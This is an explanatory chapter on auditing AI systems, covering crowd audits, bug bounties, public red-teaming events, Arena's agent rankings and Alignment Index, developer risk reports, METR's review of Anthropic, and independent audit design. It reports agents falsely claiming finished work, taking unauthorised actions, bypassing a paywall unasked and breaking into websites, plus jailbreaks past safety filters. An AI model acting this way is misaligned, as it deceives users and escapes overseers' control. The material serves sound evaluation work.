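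Users can also be wrong together. Many small business owners suspected that Yelp's review filter penalised firms that did not buy advertising, but the fact that many people shared this suspicion did not show it was true. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, a 2023 paper, notes that these audits are far less structured than expert ones and that some have prompted experts to test the same systems more rigorously. This division of work is sensible because users are good at finding possible faults for experts to measure.

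### Tools for user audits

Researchers have built tools to make such searches more systematic. In 2022 Lam and colleagues introduced "end-user audits" with IndieLabel, a system for examining software that classifies text. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that their work showed non-technical people can lead large investigations if they have help forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and presenting it. The paper also describes a later tool for collecting users' own accounts of success and failure.

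In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. After a short introduction, 45 university students searched for harmful outputs for 40 minutes and could continue in a forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, about 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. Comparison often revealed the problem. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with clearly better ones for "Indian people".

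The students took more than 12 minutes on average to file a first report. Those who read more worked examples reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), though keener students may have done more of both. Students who read many examples also tended to submit close variations on them, which add little coverage.

Deng and colleagues then recruited 84 crowd workers to judge whether each report was clear and whether they could understand why its writer found the output harmful. The second question is better than "Is this harmful?" when few of the workers belong to the group harmed. Ten industry practitioners also reviewed the reports and found them useful. But no team of specialists searched the same model for comparison, so the study can't show how much their findings would have overlapped with the public's.

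An evaluator with two separate teams can estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose a crowd finds 30 distinct faults, specialists find 20, and 10 are on both lists. If the searches are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. Together the teams have found 40, which leaves about 20. In practice some faults are easier to find than others, which increases the overlap, so the true number missed is probably higher.

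Companies often use ordinary crowdwork platforms for this kind of search. Deng and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which practitioners struggled to get useful findings from these platforms, and *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study that designed auditing tools with teachers in Hawai‘i, raises the same concern. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents that suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft reports and combine the findings for the developer. The agents should save time, but the search could become narrower if people copy their suggestions as readily as the students copied worked examples.

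### Bounties and public red teaming

A bounty pays people for the faults they find. In 2021 Twitter held its first bias bounty, on the image-cropping software that its users had criticised. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up bounties for AI systems, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many cover mainly security and leave out bias or misinformation. Some are open only to invited researchers. A low number of bias reports from such a programme is not evidence of how biased the system is.

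Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, also draws large crowds. The DEF CON hacker conference held public red-teaming events in 2023 and August 2024. At the second, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in its safety filter. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that 495 people submitted 200 reports over two days and received $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

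The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. They returned most reports at the first review, usually because a report showed one bad answer of a known kind. Participants often improved their reports after discussing them with the judges.

McGregor and colleagues don't say exactly what share of reports was accepted, but the payments put rough limits on it. The judges offered $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. One security engineer earned $2,350, including two payments of $500 and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. If there were no other bonuses, the judges made between 20 and 110 awards, or at most 55 for every 100 reports. The engineer received almost a third of the money, so the event depended less on the size of the crowd than the attendance suggests.

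The $50 payments kept people interested but also encouraged them to mass-produce attempts to get past the filter. After the first day the judges stopped paying for single examples of this kind. An organiser can avoid changing the rules midway by capping small payments from the start.

Participants in the event got past the safeguards in ways that the developer's safety programme had not accounted for. A policy researcher also showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and that its documentation could be read as approving that use. The developer changed the documentation to rule it out, which warns careful readers but does not stop the model from giving the advice. The judges discovered that the event's set-up had made the filter more permissive than expected, so some reports may have described faults in the set-up rather than in OLMo or the filter as normally used.

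Public red teaming has since grown much larger. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes tests of 50 AI agents from ten leading developers on a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants got the agents to violate policies 60,000 times, about once every 25 chats, and succeeded against every agent. Between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

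These results are strong evidence that a determined attacker could defeat the agents of the time. The rate of one in 25 does not measure how often ordinary chats go wrong, because the participants were trying to cause violations. The 60,000 violations may also come from a smaller number of separate faults, since people can reuse a successful attack.

### From report to repair

A report is useful only if someone can check it. To check the ibuprofen case, the developer needs the full conversation, the date, the version of the model and whether the user reached it through the website or another company's app. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for AI flaws and found that most recorded only the model's name or left such details to a free-text box. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms make each report easier to act on but attract fewer reports, so a sensible form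 requires a few details and lets the reporter add more.

Next, someone has to reproduce the fault. AI models give different answers to the same question, and a single bad answer may fall within a failure rate that the developer has already disclosed. Suppose the developer of the health chatbot states that it gives a warning in 98% of relevant conversations. One missing warning is consistent with that rate. But if the checker writes 100 new questions of the same kind and eight replies lack the warning, the stated rate is probably wrong, because a chatbot that met it would miss eight or more warnings in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

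The questions must be new, because someone who asks thousands of questions and submits only the worst answers can make any model look broken. At DEF CON, the organisers recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide the good answers. Spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

The checker then groups complaints by cause. Complaints about ten different painkillers may all come from one fault, while two complaints about ibuprofen may come from separate faults if one reply omits a warning and the other gives the wrong dose. The number of complaints in each group is worth recording as a weak sign of how many people meet the problem, but a common spelling mistake should not rank above a rare error that leads to poisoning.

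Severity depends on how bad the harm is, how many people could suffer it and how easily it happens. Judging it often requires specialist knowledge. The DEF CON judges consulted legal experts and often had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful, partly because that can depend on the user's purpose or country. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. That is reasonable for a small developer, but one that sells its chatbot to clinics should hire someone who can judge the reports, such as a pharmacist.

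The reporter or organiser must also notify the right company or companies. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same fault probably affects the competitors' systems too. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

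FLARE-AI is a free tool with six required questions that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. Its creators consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations while designing it, and several recipients, including the security centre CERT, have agreed to connect to it. They have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs.

The last step is publishing the report, which warns users and lets other developers check their own systems but can also show attackers what to try before a repair is ready. Delaying a report of a missing drug warning protects almost nobody. A short delay makes sense if the report describes a way round a safety filter, but the publication date should be agreed in advance so that the developer can't postpone it forever. Some evidence should never go into an ordinary report. Possessing images of child sexual abuse, for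 example, can be a crime even for someone reporting them, yet only one of the 12 systems explained what to do.

### Legal protection for testers

People who look for faults may break a company's terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against people or suspend their accounts for doing public-interest research, as long as they act in good faith and follow established disclosure practices.

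The main question is who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic then reserved that decision to themselves, which gives testers little protection when their reports are embarrassing. Companies reasonably worry that an attacker who gets caught could claim to be a researcher. An outside reviewer could decide disputed cases.

Since then, developers have made more progress on reporting channels than on protection. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described researchers' liability as a difficult question, and noted that the European Union's AI Act is beginning to require reports of incidents involving high-risk systems. Requiring companies to report harm is useful, but it doesn't protect a volunteer who finds a fault before anyone is hurt. An organiser of a public search should get the developer's written permission, listing the permitted tests, before inviting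 anyone to take part.

### Agent Arena's signals

Most people who encounter a fault never file a report, but many complain to the AI system itself. Arena collects such complaints through Agent Mode, in which a model carries out a long task such as building a website, using tools to search the web, write files and run commands. Agent Mode produces no second answer to compare, so for its Agent Arena ranking, launched in June 2026, Arena examines the record of each session for "signals" of success or failure.

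| Signal | What it measures | How it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | Whether the user's final verdict on the task is approval or disapproval | Formerly called Confirmed Success |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint | None since June |
| Steerability | How well the model avoids and responds to corrections | Until 30 September, counted only turns that followed a correction |
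| Bash Reliability | How often a command fails through the model's own mistake | Until 12 October, measured how quickly the model recovered from a failure |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model tries to use a tool that does not exist | No longer among the signals in the November index |

An update on 18 November set out the four remaining signals, which Arena weights equally.

The autumn changes corrected an error in the old Steerability score, which, as Arena acknowledged, gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10 of 100 tasks and fixes five after a correction, while model B makes mistakes in 40 and fixes 30. Counting only the share of mistakes fixed, B scores 75% and A scores 50%, even though B leaves ten tasks broken and A leaves five. An AI judge now also decides which failed commands were the model's fault, because the earlier fixed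 rules had counted some harmless results as errors.

Arena assigns a model to each session at random and does not tell the user which one it is. As Arena explains the calculation, in simplified form,

net improvement of a model = average result in its sessions − average result across all models, with each model counted equally

If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, their scores relative to the average are +10, 0 and −10 points. Adding a fourth model that succeeds in 80% raises the average from 60% to 65%, so the first three models' scores fall to +5, −5 and −15 even though those models have not changed.

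People use different models for different work, which is the biggest problem in comparing models from ordinary use. Suppose two models both fail in 4% of coding sessions and 1% of writing sessions. If 80% of the first model's sessions are coding and 80% of the second's are writing, the first will fail in 3.4% of sessions and the second in 1.6%. The first looks about twice as bad, although the two perform equally well on each kind of work. Random assignment deals with this problem by giving both models about the same mix of work.

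The mix of tasks does not suit every buyer. In one week of about 160,000 tasks, 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% were research and 10.2% were work with images or video. A clinic's tasks would be very different, so Arena also publishes separate indexes for coding, office work and chat. Arena also sometimes switches models mid-session to save a task that is about to fail. Depending on how it counts those sessions, this could hide some failures or attribute them to the wrong model.

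The signals can also disagree. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models on 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points at its highest setting. But users confirmed success slightly more often with Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Fable's lead came from the other signals. Fable's median task also cost $33.11, about four times as much as Sonnet's. A buyer who mainly wants finished tasks may not need the top-ranked model.

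### The Arena Alignment Index

User feedback misses any fault that the user does not notice. An agent may report that it has tested a program when it has not, and a satisfied user will click "approve". In its June analysis, Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete. On 8 October 2026 it launched the Alignment Index, which looks for three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, for example by deleting files without permission.
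- **False attribution:** it credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts, such as an instruction the user never gave.
- **Deceptive completion:** it claims to have finished a task that it has not finished.

A reviewer can find these only by comparing what the agent said with what the user wrote and what the agent did. Reading the index's 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours, so software almost certainly does most of the reviewing. Its accuracy matters a lot because serious failures are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used purpose-built AI judges on real coding sessions and found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of them.

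Suppose a judge catches 90% of such failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound sessions. Of 1,000 sessions, 18 contain a failure, and the judge catches about 16 of them. It also flags about 10 of the other 982, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. If it wrongly flags one model more often than another because of its blunt style, the ranking will partly reflect style. People can correct for these errors by rechecking a random sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions from each model.

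The index launched with 27 models and an average of about 3,300 sessions per model. At a failure rate of 1.8%, the margin of error is roughly 0.45 percentage points, which is small enough to separate a model that fails in 1% of sessions from one that fails in 2%, but too large to rank models with similar failure rates. Arena reported that newer generations did better and placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best, although Grok 4.7 later did badly in Gray Swan's structured test of cheating.

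The users' tasks also limit how much misconduct can occur. An agent asked to write a poem has few chances to delete anything. In August, Arena began letting agents work on users' code on GitHub, where agents could do more damage. A model tested mostly before that change could look safer than one tested after it, so the fairest comparison uses sessions from the same weeks.

### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

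The number of reports about a system depends on much more than how often it fails:

reports = conversations × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

Suppose two health chatbots collect complaints for a month.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 3% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 5% |
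| Share of those reported | 5% | 5% |
| Reports | 100 | 15 |

Chatbot B fails three times as often as chatbot A but receives less than a sixth as many reports, because it has fewer users and its faults are harder to spot. Dividing reports by the number of conversations corrects only for the difference in users. The result is 100 reports per million conversations for A and 75 for B, so A still wrongly appears to fail more often.

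Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. The number may double after a developer adds a "report" button or offers a reward, even if the system has improved. It may fall because users have given up complaining. A developer that treats a low count as a success also has a reason to make its reporting form hard to find.

An evaluator needs two things to estimate the failure rate: a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody complained about, and reviewers who can recognise the fault. The reviewers learn what to look for from the public's reports. If pharmacists find a missing warning in 12 of 1,000 sampled conversations about painkillers, the rate is about 1.2%, give or take 0.7 percentage points. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers in every million such conversations.

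## Reading a developer's assessment of its own system

Usually only a chatbot's developer can supply a random sample of its conversations for pharmacists to check. Outsiders also depend on the developer for most of what they know about how it trained the system and what went wrong during training. Anyone judging an AI system will therefore spend some time reading the developer's account of it.

### What developers publish

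A developer publishes a system card with a new model, reporting the tests it ran, the faults it found and the safeguards it added. A safety policy sets out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. In a risk report, a newer kind of document, the company periodically argues that the danger from all its models is acceptably low.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on three dangers: models that do serious harm on their own initiative, the automation of AI research, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The first of these divides its argument into eight claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists ways in which the argument could fail. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The numbered claims help a sceptical reader. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in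 *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false.

Some of the information in the assessment could have come only from the company. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using a model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anyone who judged the company's abilities by its public models would not have known about Model 2's higher score.

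Internal incidents are just as hard to see from outside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia while working on an internal statistics project. Nobody had asked it to do this.

### How much developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared the evidence on social effects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions in 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously.

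Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the model cost, or who did the content moderation. In interviews, developers' staff told the researchers that such disclosures often got low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulation required them. The study counted what developers reported, so a company may have run tests that it did not publish, though these are of little more use to a buyer than tests that were never run.

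*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models after release.

The fall probably overstates how much any one company changed, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, including xAI. The low average is informative even without a comparison to earlier editions. But a high score means only that a company disclosed a lot, and its disclosures could still be wrong or describe an unsafe product.

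### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has compared several of Anthropic's assessments with evidence from inside the company. Its first review of the company's claims about automated research covered the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

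METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the conclusion had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and each answer in a survey of that size accounts for about six percentage points.

In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less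 than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets its threshold at a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

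Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its central estimate, but it left out the information readers most needed, which was how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews, read the private risk report, and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

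METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that a redaction had occurred and whether a conclusion depended on it.

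Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The part of their assessment that readers can see is based on an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis of the benchmark index | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
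|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The published evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 20% above METR's baseline, the main estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, which is below the threshold. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers cannot check that figure because its main support is redacted.

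Readers have other reasons to treat METR's judgement with some caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

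Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. In the same week, Anthropic warned in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

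This agreement makes the finding more credible, but less so than if the company were admitting something against its own interests. A company about to sell shares may be happy for investors to hear that its research is twice as fast.

### Why a speed-up of 12 can mean a speed-up of two

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, shows how the estimate could be consistent with only a doubling of progress.

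Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the work,

speed-up in finding methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

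Researchers would then have to work four (2²) to nine (3²) times as fast. The required speedup grows as they use up the easy discoveries, and Cotra's rough guess is that it is ten times today.

The assumption that work and experiments matter equally is made for convenience, and a different split would change the answer a lot. Even so, a reader who sees "AI makes us several times faster" in a company's report should find out whether the claim refers to typing code, completing a project or producing a better model.

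### The case for self-assessment

Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the date it covered. METR's review of one section came out almost three months later, when the company had newer models. The developer's own tests are often the only ones that can be ready in time for a decision about whether to release a model next week.

Developers' assessments of their own systems also take less work than outside ones. METR's project took about 27 person-weeks, and some of that time must have been spent learning things that Anthropic's staff already knew. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. An outsider would struggle to learn such things without the company's help.

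Developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a worse admission in the same document, that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

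Mowshowitz lists further failures that Anthropic disclosed, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources. He expected at least as many mistakes but did not expect the company to reveal them all. He says his favourable view depends on the company not having silently omitted the worst.

Such admissions are believable for the same reason as OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the document, since a company may disclose some failures and withhold others. It also can't disclose failures it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

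### Five things to check

The name on the card may cover several versions. Meta, for example, entered a customised version of Llama 4 on Arena. A buyer should check that the exact version, settings and safeguards the developer tested match those of the product on sale, and look for the date when the evidence ends.

The easiest way to find which tests are missing from the card is to compare it with the developer's previous card and a competitor's. A test that has disappeared may have become too easy to be useful, or the new model may have done badly on it. Some subjects never appear. For example, none of the tests OpenAI required before its 2025 update to GPT-4o measured flattery.

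Developers usually set their own thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz found the new wording on weapons narrower, because it considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but readers should also apply the old one and see whether the verdict changes.

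Readers can check whether anyone could repeat the result, which requires the questions, the settings, the number of attempts and the marking rules. If the developer keeps the questions secret so that models cannot train on them, it can still let an outsider run the test.

METR's reviews vary widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The November team had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. A lack of redactions is therefore poor evidence that a review was thorough. The best combination is wide access with few important redactions, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR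 stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the company's research. The five checks show how much a reader could have concluded from that number.

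| Check | Result for the claim of "at least 1.5 times" |
|---|---|
| Version | The number describes research across the company, where staff also use unreleased models. It is not a measurement of Opus 5.5 alone. |
| Missing tests | Unreleased models can change the estimate. A later card, for a Haiku model, gave about 1.7, and METR's figure with more internal models was about 1.9. |
| Threshold | Anthropic set it at two. "At least 1.5" is true both below and above it. |
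| Repeatability | Outsiders can test the public models but not the internal ones. With the internal scores, METR still got anything from 1.1 to 2.9. |
| Outside access | METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before release, but its study of the speed-up continued for another five weeks. |

A careful reader in September would have concluded that research had become much faster and that Anthropic had not ruled out a doubling. Someone who remembered only "1.5" would have been surprised in November.

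METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes a 22 September summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation. The summary supports only the claims that METR tested, though a reader could easily take it as outside support for every number in the card.

The speed-up figure is of little use to a clinic that wants to build a health chatbot on Opus 5.5, but the clinic can ask the same questions about any medical score in the card. The tests missing from the card will probably matter most, especially any on questions that leave out details such as the name of a tablet.

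## Commissioning and judging an independent audit

If a developer's system card doesn't include a test for missing drug warnings, a clinic can pay someone outside the company to run one. Before signing a contract, the clinic has to decide what counts as a failure, which product the auditor will examine and how much the auditor may see. It also has to decide how long the work will last, who pays, who may publish the result and what happens afterwards.

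AEF-1 (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025) is a useful standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, including adequate access, computing power and time, freedom to choose methods and draw conclusions, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

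*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits of the leading developers should work and how far current practice falls short. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations and would gain from a larger market for them. Their account of the shortcomings is easier to trust because much of it criticises their own field.

### Setting the criteria

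An auditor can check a system against a standard but cannot certify that it is "safe" in general. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy, without specifying much of what it must contain. The clinic will therefore have to write most of its own criteria. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that covers both how a team built and deployed a system and what results it produces.

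Suppose the clinic decides to accept its chatbot only if it omits a necessary drug warning in fewer than 2% of relevant conversations. The auditor has to use this limit to set the number of test questions and the pass mark.

| Test | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 questions, no failures allowed | 5% | 47% |
| 500 questions, up to four failures allowed | 3% | 89% |

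Both tests nearly always reject the bad chatbot, but the shorter one also rejects a good chatbot about half the time. The clinic should fix the number of questions and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise someone will be tempted to add questions until the chatbot passes. Because doctors often disagree about borderline answers, at least two pharmacists should grade each reply, and the contract should state what happens when they differ.

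The developer should not see the questions in advance or train on them afterwards. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule out such training, which could spoil the questions for the next audit.

### Choosing the scope

An audit can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. All of them could affect the clinic:

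- **The wrong model.** The auditor tests the developer's best model, but the clinic uses a cheaper one.
- **Changed settings.** The auditor tests the right model, but the developer later relaxes a filter or changes the sources it searches.
- **Safe parts, unsafe whole.** The model puts the ibuprofen warning at the end of its reply, and the clinic's app cuts off long replies.
- **Protection in the wrong place.** The public website is secure, but patients' conversations sit on a poorly protected server behind it.

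Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's whole organisation, including unreleased models, computing hardware and how managers make decisions. That is sensible for someone worried about a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally. A clinic has a narrower question and should have the auditor test the finished service through the same app that patients use. The auditor should also confirm that the tested version is the one in use, and report anything left out of the audit and why.

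The contract should let the auditor widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. If the pharmacists notice that the chatbot also gets children's doses wrong, they should not have to ignore it because the contract mentioned only drug combinations.

### What each level of access lets an auditor test

Most outside evaluators can only send questions and read the answers, as a customer would. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this kind of testing can reveal failures but is weak evidence that there are no others. It also shows little about why a failure happened.

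| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's questions | How often the chatbot omits a warning on a chosen set of questions |
| Grey-box | Also some of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities of its next words | Whether it considered the kidney risk, and how close it came to a different answer |
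| White-box | Also the model's internal numbers, or weights, and its design | Which wordings suppress the warning, found by automated search; whether further training brings back behaviour that the developer thought it had removed |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, usage logs and staff | Whether the test questions were in the training data; how often patients ask about drug combinations; whether staff followed the company's own rules |

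The last row is separate from the other three. For its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, METR used interviews and internal data, but its staff never tried the unreleased models. An auditor with the weights but no logs could explain a failure but wouldn't know how many patients it had affected.

An auditor can answer the clinic's basic question about missing warnings with only black-box access and a good set of questions. Grey-box access is worth negotiating if the auditor has to explain the failures or suspects that the model behaves differently under test. White-box access matters most when someone may try to defeat the safeguards, because an automated search can find weaknesses that a human tester would miss.

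Deeper access also puts the developer at risk of losing trade secrets or having its model stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential files in a closed environment. The closed environment should also prevent the developer from watching the tests. One such system has had trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models not in commercial use.

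In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic training documents. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that the leading companies have since committed to letting outsiders examine their operations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators get the same access senior employees have when assessing the same risks. A reader of an audit can apply that benchmark by checking what the developer's safety staff saw that the auditor did not.

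### Time, cost and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
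| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that reaches the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

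The level measures how strong the evidence is, not how safe the system is. For example, an AAL-2 audit could show quite firmly that a developer's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so a clean result rules out only fairly obvious problems.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 for the leaders among them. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year, and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

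These prices are for examining a developer, which is a far larger job than the clinic's test of 500 replies. If two pharmacists each spend three minutes on every reply, the grading takes 50 hours, or £2,000 at £40 an hour. Writing the questions and analysing the results would add to the cost, but organisations that could never afford AAL-1 can afford a narrow audit.

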